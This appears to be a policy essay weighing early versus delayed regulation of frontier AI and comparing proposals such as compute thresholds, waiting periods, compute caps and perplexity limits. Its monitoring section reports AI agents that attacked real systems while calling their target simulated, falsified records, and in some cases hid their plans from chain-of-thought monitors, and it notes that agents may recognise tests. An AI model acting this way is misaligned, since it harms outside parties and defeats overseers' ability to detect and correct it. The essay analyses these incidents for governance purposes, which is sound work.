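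The incidents support both sides of the debate over when to regulate. They weaken the argument that people will get no chance to learn from a survivable accident, because several such accidents have happened and AISI changed its practice within about two months. They also confirm that developers can train a model for safety, test it extensively and still not know what it will do on a long, difficult task. This evidence readily supports requirements for secure testing and incident reports. The case for halting development also depends on the premise that the next accident could be much worse.

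### What monitors can and cannot detect

Developers monitor their models mainly by reading what the models write. A frontier model usually works through a problem in a running text called a "chain of thought", which a second AI model can scan for signs of trouble. The chain of thought was crucial to both investigations. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI could not have understood its incident at all without it.

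Monitoring a model's written reasoning fails when that reasoning makes a harmful action look harmless. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably not have raised an alarm, because Mythos 5 had argued that its target was simulated. A monitor cannot safely accept that claim, because models sometimes describe their situation as a simulation when they are doing real work, as OpenAI found in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

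A monitor also can't rely on the model to mention the harm. In the replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. There can also be too much text for people to read. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their automated search for falsified records missed some cases they knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

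Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan an attack without writing the plan down, a monitor would have only the model's actions to judge.

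Interpretability researchers try to get around this by examining the activity inside the neural network. They originally aimed to explain completely how a model works, which would ideally let an inspector check for hidden goals, but this has proved very difficult. Google DeepMind's team had turned to more practical aims by December 2025, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months.

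Translating a model's internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. These tools could reveal a plan the model never wrote down, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Developers therefore could not currently comply with a law that required them to prove, by examining a model's internal activity, that it has no dangerous goals.

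## The case for waiting until the danger is better understood

A person can take the incidents of 2026 seriously and still want governments to delay strict rules. Some opponents of early rules expect legislators to restrict the wrong things. Others worry more about the people who will die of diseases that better AI might have cured.

### Rules aimed at the wrong thing

AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and others, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report does not take a side or recommend a policy.

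The report's own findings show how quickly evidence goes out of date. It was published in February 2026, using research from before December 2025, and found that AI agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was just over three hours.

Thresholds in existing laws are becoming outdated too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's compute threshold is a fixed number, while the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate training runs grow tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold meant for a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. It can also miss dangerous systems. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses after training, although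 much of the recent progress comes from that compute.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that regulators designed their rules for an earlier kind of AI, which found patterns in large datasets, and that these rules are poorly suited to language models. It preferred regulating particular applications case by case.

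Such a policy would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test, before anyone had put them to use. Waiting also does not produce evidence by itself. AI companies hold most of the relevant information, and governments are more likely to get it if they require incident reports and access for outside evaluators.

Bengio no longer thinks the dilemma is evenly balanced. He co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which warned in July that clear evidence might arrive only after governments had lost the chance to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had recently done things that would be crimes if a human did them, and he called for action now. Uncertainty about the danger is therefore a weak argument against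 rules that gather information, but a much stronger one against a detailed list of technical requirements, which could be obsolete before it takes effect.

### A technology that spreads slowly

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but gradually, and they reject the idea that AI is a separate species that might take over. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good.

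Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect slow change because organisations have to adapt before they can make good use of a new technology. In medicine, for example, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* notes that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want governments to make trials faster where this is safe, and to prepare for AI's harms in the same practical way.

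Narayanan and Kapoor call this preparation "resilience". It includes protecting power grids and hospitals against attack, and giving public agencies the staff to respond when something goes wrong. The alternative is nonproliferation, keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one company publishes an equally capable model, the protection is gone. In passages quoted by Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, they add that extraordinary interventions respond to harms nobody has demonstrated, restrict people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and bypass normal government processes.

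Narayanan and Kapoor tested part of their view by having AI agents carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. Agents do far better on tasks where a computer can check the answer. In September 2026, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI now does by pointing out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet release software only moderately faster. People still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify, and he thinks this bottleneck helps them stay in control.

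In the main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project dispute that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. They also object to setting a risk aside because it is speculative or not yet immediate. The evidence on spread is mixed. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and people adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer. But asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller step than letting AI run a company.

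Slow adoption also protects society better against a gradual loss of control than against a sudden one. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to AI researchers, that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (RSI). He described full RSI, with no people in the process, in his September comment as the point where human control can break down. He considers it a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds.

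Resilience also has a practical difficulty, because it requires far more people to act and invest than nonproliferation does. A law on frontier training binds a handful of companies, whereas every hospital needs its own defences. This is a reason to start building resilience early, and a government can pursue nonproliferation at the same time.

### What delay costs in lives

In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom wanted researchers to solve the problem of control before anyone built a superintelligence. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the harm that delay could do. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

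His first calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Building it then raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% would be worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

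Almost nobody proposes never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In his basic model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying in that year and missing a successful launch. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)].

Here *p* is the initial risk and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is *m* (1/40) before superintelligence and *n* (1/1,400) afterwards. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows some results.

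| Initial risk of catastrophe | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | Launch at once | Launch at once | 7 months |
| **20%** | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| **50%** | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| **80%** | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only if the danger is great and safety work reduces it at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if that work is very slow and is soon unnecessary if it is fast. Bostrom finds that valuing the near future more highly, or being averse to risk, lengthens the delays somewhat. People who are old or seriously ill have reason to prefer an earlier launch than healthy young people do.

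Under these results, launching can be justified even when the risk is high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula favors launching once it is down to 19%. This threshold is high partly because the model overstates how many people die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With the lower death rate, the threshold drops to about 6%. The right figure for a long delay lies somewhere in between, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

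A more basic objection is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living, and he notes that if those generations count, his own work from 2003 could justify very long delays. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

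Bostrom's fuller model also makes a weaker case against regulation than the 97% figure alone. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for a few months or years, before full deployment. His argument is a strong objection to a long general ban but a weak one to a safety test that delays a model by weeks, and it supports having the means to pause at the right time.

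### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

Suppose a government bans large training runs for a year but restricts nothing else. Companies keep building data centres, and researchers keep improving algorithms. When the ban ends, companies can use all the new hardware and algorithms at once. Researchers call this unused potential an "overhang". Bostrom warns that it could make progress more explosive than if AI had advanced steadily, and that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

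Chan and colleagues estimate that better software halves the compute needed for a given model every four and a half months, so after a year-long ban a company would need only about a sixth as much. If the compute available for training also kept doubling every six months, there would be four times as much of it. Together, these changes would make the first training run after the ban roughly as effective as a run 25 times larger than the last one before it.

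The calculation assumes that the ban changes nothing else, which is unlikely. Investors pay for data centres because they expect better models, and many would spend less if companies could not train any. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. If OpenAI's chief scientist is right that important advances depend on access to compute, a ban that covered large experiments would slow progress on algorithms too. Even the full jump would only take AI to roughly the level it would have reached without the ban. The danger is in getting there in one step, which a government could avoid by requiring companies to scale up in stages after the ban ends.

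The overhang is therefore mainly an argument against a short, narrow ban on training. Pacing largely avoids the problem because training never stops. The problem is most serious under a long ban, when chips and algorithms could improve until people can build dangerous AI on home computers. Yudkowsky and Soares try to prevent this by also restricting chips and algorithm research, but their rules would intrude much further into ordinary computing and science.

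### Who gains from early rules

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear to pursue a strategy of regulatory capture. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

The political scientist Dave Karpf is suspicious of Anthropic for different reasons. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to Amodei's plan for slowing AI down. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to impose on everyone. He adds that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

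Karpf's main example is the plan for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects AI evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's role as auditor of the energy company Enron, whose fraud Andersen failed to stop.

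Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which answers part of this. But he also writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, Anthropic, the leader in late 2026, stays ahead.

Sacks and Karpf both think Anthropic is acting out of self-interest, but only Sacks's criticism is a reason to regulate less. Karpf wants the government to write the rules itself and enforce them more aggressively. A law can also spare start-ups. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends burdens proportionate to risk and explains how thresholds can exempt smaller developers, just as American labour law exempts some small businesses from keeping certain records. Few start-ups could afford a training run large enough to exceed the thresholds now in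 use.

Which companies benefit depends on the rule. Expensive tests are hardest on companies trying to catch up, because they have less revenue to pay for them. A limit on the most capable models restrains the leader first and lets the others close the gap. Suspicion of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to examine who drafted a rule and who pays the inspectors, but not a reason to have no rule.

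### Precaution in both directions

People often defend early rules with some version of "better safe than sorry", which lawyers formalize as the precautionary principle. Its strong form makes people who create a risk prove that their activity is safe, and requires regulation even without evidence that serious harm is likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected this form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because "it leads in no directions at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids both. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a loss of control, but it might also prevent the cure for a future pandemic.

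Sunstein also suspects that people apply the principle selectively. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas teaching resource, he thinks the principle's supporters focus on the losses a new technology might cause and overlook the benefits lost by restricting it.

Bostrom gives more than a dozen examples of how a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it matters. An exemption for national security could move AI research into secret military programmes. The authorities that enforce a worldwide ban could become oppressive, or the ban could become permanent without anyone deciding it should.

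Supporters of precaution reply that the possible harms are unequal. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a potential failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, recommends a "maximin" strategy for AI, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin does not require knowing the probabilities, which nobody knows for AI.

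Price's rule also applies to the dangers of regulation, one of which, a permanent worldwide tyranny, would be a very bad failure. If both policies could end in extinction, one through AI and the other through a pandemic that AI would have stopped, maximin gives no clear answer and regulators still have to estimate probabilities.

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) argues that weaker versions of precaution are compatible with support for innovation, because both require regulators to weigh the consequences of mistaken decisions. Sunstein's criticism defeats precaution as a slogan, but a government can still compare risks to determine which rules reduce danger overall.

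### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei now wants to slow AI down, but he thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 "made little sense". He asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were barely capable of deception or hacking, so using them to study how advanced AI might go wrong would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in informative ways, and he believes one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

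This is a good argument about research, and it fits Bostrom's view that a late pause achieves the most. It is less convincing about government. In 2023, lawmakers could have used more time to hire experts and draft legislation, neither of which requires a misbehaving model. A late pause depends on that preparation, since a government without inspectors or legal powers cannot impose one at short notice.

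Amodei's reasoning also doesn't determine when to stop waiting. Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so someone can always argue that a slowdown would be more useful later. But the danger grows at the same time. Ideally, companies would slow down when a more capable model would add more danger than knowledge, but nobody can tell exactly when that is, and a government that aims for the last safe moment has no margin for error.

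Bostrom describes the opposite temptation, to keep postponing the launch of a safe superintelligence because today never feels like the right day. People can avoid both problems more easily if they agree in advance on what would change their minds.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Such an agreement, called an "if-then commitment", names a capability and what must happen once a model has it. For example, if a model can substantially help beginners make a biological weapon, its developer must protect it better against theft and monitor its use. Several AI companies have voluntarily adopted such commitments, and Bengio and colleagues want laws that work the same way. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that these commitments settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed, and recommends that states verify and enforce them.

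Strict duties that apply only once a model reaches a set threshold of danger would answer several objections to early rules. They impose little burden before then, and if AI never becomes that dangerous, they never apply.

But someone still has to choose the capabilities in advance, and can choose badly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes two models that completed the same simulated cyberattack. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which put it above the company's threshold for hacking, and OpenAI introduced safeguards and restricted access to some abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking. It limited access to the model anyway, though no commitment required it to. A common legal threshold would have covered both companies.

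Supporters of early rules worry that the trigger may fail or come too late. If a capable agent can recognise a test and hide what it would do, a law that takes effect only after a bad result might never take effect. Bostrom's model of safety testing shows a milder version of the problem. He assumes that a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. A few such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing still improves the outcome in his model, because developers launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. He concedes that a law allowing deployment only once a system meets safety standards would be hard to write precisely enough.

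The government also has to be ready when the trigger is met. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* stresses that states need to know well beforehand who will act, and with what authority and resources. When the trigger is met, the company may have a very valuable model to sell, and will have a strong incentive to ask legislators for an exception. A law that takes effect automatically is harder to stall than a new bill, but the legislature can still repeal it.

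Conditional rules therefore work best when the trigger is something an inspector can observe directly, such as how much of a company's AI research still involves people. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) for early warning, although they doubt it is close. OpenAI, in a statement Narayanan quotes, opposes fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". Agreement on what to watch is unusually broad, but there is disagreement over where to draw the line. Narayanan would have regulation apply once no human is left in the process, while the AI Futures Project wants companies to slow down before AI can replace their best researchers. If research sped up sharply without people in the process, a law that took effect only at that point might leave regulators a few months to act.

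## What an early rule would restrict

If a rule takes effect only after a trigger, officials must be able to measure that trigger, and lawmakers must decide what a developer has to stop doing once the threshold is crossed. In late 2026 there was no agreement on either. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that pacing had become popular in Washington and San Francisco although nobody knew what it meant. He warned that policymakers would adopt a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one first.

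### Training compute

The best-known legal thresholds for training compute are 10^25 floating-point operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California. A developer can work out before training begins whether its next model will cross them, and no other trigger can be determined so definitely that early. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of weights the model uses times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model that uses one trillion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold. An inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran.

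The same amount of compute produces a better model every year. Suppose a company finished a model in January 2025 that took 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold. Chan and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match a given model halves every four and a half months. At that pace, a competitor could match the company's model with 10^26 operations in mid-May 2025, about 3 × 10^25 in January 2026 and 10^25 in August 2026. By January 2027 it would need only 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold, so a rule using either threshold would cover the original model but not the competitor's equally capable one.

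In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that people usually overestimate how much computation the models took. A rule that applied a 10^26 threshold to each model separately would have missed most of the leading company's models that year.

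Legislators could lower the threshold as software improves, but they would need to know how fast that happens. Economists have published estimates that differ on whether algorithms become three or ten times more efficient each year. At the lower rate, the threshold should fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in about two years, and at the higher rate, in one. A falling threshold would also cover more and more developers who use old methods and are far from the frontier. Compute is still useful for deciding which companies to inspect, because a frontier company needs a great many chips even if no single model crosses the threshold.

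### Capability tests

The alternative is to measure what a finished model can do. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual method. The developer names in advance a capability that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic training build a biological weapon. Testers then have two groups of novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, one with the model's help and one without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

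Such trials are slow and can be hard to interpret. Suppose two out of 20 novices succeed alone and five out of 20 succeed with the model. The model may have more than doubled their chances, but the gap could easily be luck. A larger trial would settle whether the model helped, but it would cost more and might end after the company has finished its next model.

If a model crosses the threshold, the developer usually has to add safeguards or hold back its release. These measures come too late for models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's own capability figures, published in December, included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The latest scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A law that required tests only before public release would not yet have applied to any of the three.

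Another weakness of tests for loss of control is that a capable agent may recognise them, as Cohen warned. Tests are more trustworthy for abilities that people can direct a model to use, such as hacking, but a good result still applies only to the model with the software the testers used.

### Safety cases

A rule based on a capability test restricts nothing until someone finds a danger. If the rule requires a safety case instead, the developer may not proceed until it has shown that the risk is acceptable. Inconclusive evidence may therefore let a model pass a capability test, but it should not be enough for a safety case.

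A developer could make its case by showing that its model lacks the ability, the tendency or the opportunity to escape control. All three were difficult to rule out in late 2026. Models gain abilities with each generation, and good behaviour in tests proves little about their tendencies. Trying to isolate a model may not remove the opportunity, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated.

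The effect of requiring a safety case therefore depends on how much evidence the regulator demands. Requiring proof would amount to a pause, because no frontier developer could provide it, while accepting the developer's best judgement would let the company continue after writing a long document. Lifland expects such disputes but still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interest against their own.

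### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei outlined a federal law that combines several of these restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, covering alignment, monitoring and security. They also disclose serious incidents publicly.
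2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside assessors roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit.** A company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period has passed.
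5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The power over training and internal use addresses a concern of critics such as the Centre for Future Generations, who thought a power over releases alone would come too late. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for decisions about using these powers, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

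Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions: states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that complies with it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both. He is less convinced that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", which he thinks Amodei asserts without argument. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

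Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles without a law. It already has embedded evaluators and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

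### How a waiting period would work

Amodei suggests that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a model before using it for research, and that a qualified agency be able to extend the wait substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. An auditor would only have to know when the company finished the model and whether it had used the model for research since, so no one would have to decide whether the model is dangerous.

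Even those facts need careful definition, because a company keeps changing a model as it trains. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a procedure based on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The company would start a waiting period by sending an auditor a "hash", a short code that matches only that exact version of the model. During the wait, the company could keep training the checkpoint but could otherwise use it only for safety testing. The required wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only in large groups of agents, take longer to find.

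A company might try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count. The proposal prevents this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait, so small steps add up. In an emergency, the auditor can release a model the company has just trained early if it could stop damage that another model is already causing, but only for that purpose.

annawang considered forbidding the company to train its next model during the wait but decided against it. Developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would pile up in the meantime. The drawback of leaving training alone is that research continues with the previous model.

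### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project has put several of these measures into its forecasting model. The table shows its median estimates and a separate calculation from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the group's latest model.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
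| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI better than the top experts in nearly every field | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI better than the top experts in nearly every field | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |

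Lifland generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures are for the case where Anthropic's experiment continues throughout the period in which AI takes over research. The pretraining delay was calculated as if all other research continued, and Lifland thinks the result slightly underestimates the effect. All the estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that expects AI to replace the best human researchers within about a year.

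The delays are short because the company still has its previous model, which is only slightly worse. At the current pace of software progress, a two-month-old model is about a quarter less efficient than the newest one. If efficiency doubled every month, it would be three quarters less efficient. A fixed wait therefore slows research more as progress speeds up, as Amodei wants a control rod to do.

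But Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposal would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. They estimate that each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days when the wait is short and by 2.1 days when it lasts 60 days. A full year's delay would therefore take a waiting period of around six months or more. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a version with a wait closer to that length, in which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could take part in AI research.

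*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day wait grossly inadequate. Häggström supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each would give humanity 84 more days to live. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, whereas he wants the car to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

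Häggström's arithmetic is more favorable to Amodei than the forecasting model because it assumes no progress during the wait. In the simulations, research continues and the delay is only four or five weeks. Häggström objects on moral grounds to Amodei's refusal to adopt a wait of 60 to 90 days unless competitors do too. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

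A 14-day delay is clearly too short to gain much time, but it would also give testers two weeks with a new model before it helps to build its successor, a benefit that the delay figures leave out. If testers had discovered Claude Mythos 5's readiness to attack strangers during such a period, Anthropic could have kept the model out of its research. Lifland also sees some value in practising the procedure before more depends on it. The six-week delay also barely slows progress, but Amodei's stated reason for it was to improve security and alignment, so its success depends on what Anthropic achieves in those weeks.

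### Caps on compute for research

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the share of its compute a company may use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that devotes 64% of its compute to this research and 19% to serving customers. Under one possible limit, the research share would fall to 19% and the customer share would rise to 51%. The company could also devote more compute to safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, several times longer than a 60-day wait.

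A cap on research compute is more powerful because automated research needs compute both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. A company could not get around the cap by having its AI think more and experiment less, since thinking also uses compute. Companies might also accept a cap more readily than a pause because they could sell the compute they no longer use for research.

Inspectors would have to know what every chip is doing. Under the proposal, each company keeps a database of its workloads, recording how many chip-hours each job took, what kind of work it was, and details such as who ran it and which AI model it used. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They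 think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

The records would be useful even to a government that prefers another rule, such as a waiting period. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that an auditor cannot enforce a waiting period without them, because a company could secretly run its new model on unmonitored chips.

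Companies could also try to relabel their work. Better training methods can make a model both safer and more capable, so researchers might honestly disagree about which side of the line a project belongs on. A percentage cap also allows more research as a company grows. If a company cut research from 64% of its compute to 15% but doubled its stock of chips every six months, its research compute would return to its original level in just over a year. Larsen and Dean do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, but they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

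### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay. They write that AI should strengthen people and leave them in control, which they consider a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before exceeding each one.

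Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts four words of a text in turn, and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, or 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

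Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, known as log-perplexity or pretraining loss. In the example, it falls from 1.39 to 0.69. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most techniques in modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, so the quality of the prediction is the best thing to track. He also published OpenAI's own results, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them. The middle column below assumes natural logarithms.

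| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", still to come |

The main problem with compute thresholds is that they miss gains from more efficient pretraining. Perplexity captures these gains, since a company's score improves even if it uses no more chips. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

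However, it measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from post-training. A 2023 limit slightly beyond GPT-4 would have restrained almost nothing until 2026. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides words into tokens.

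Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own pretraining losses, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese report on the reply, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

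Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game. With almost no effort, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. If the limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of its recent incidents.

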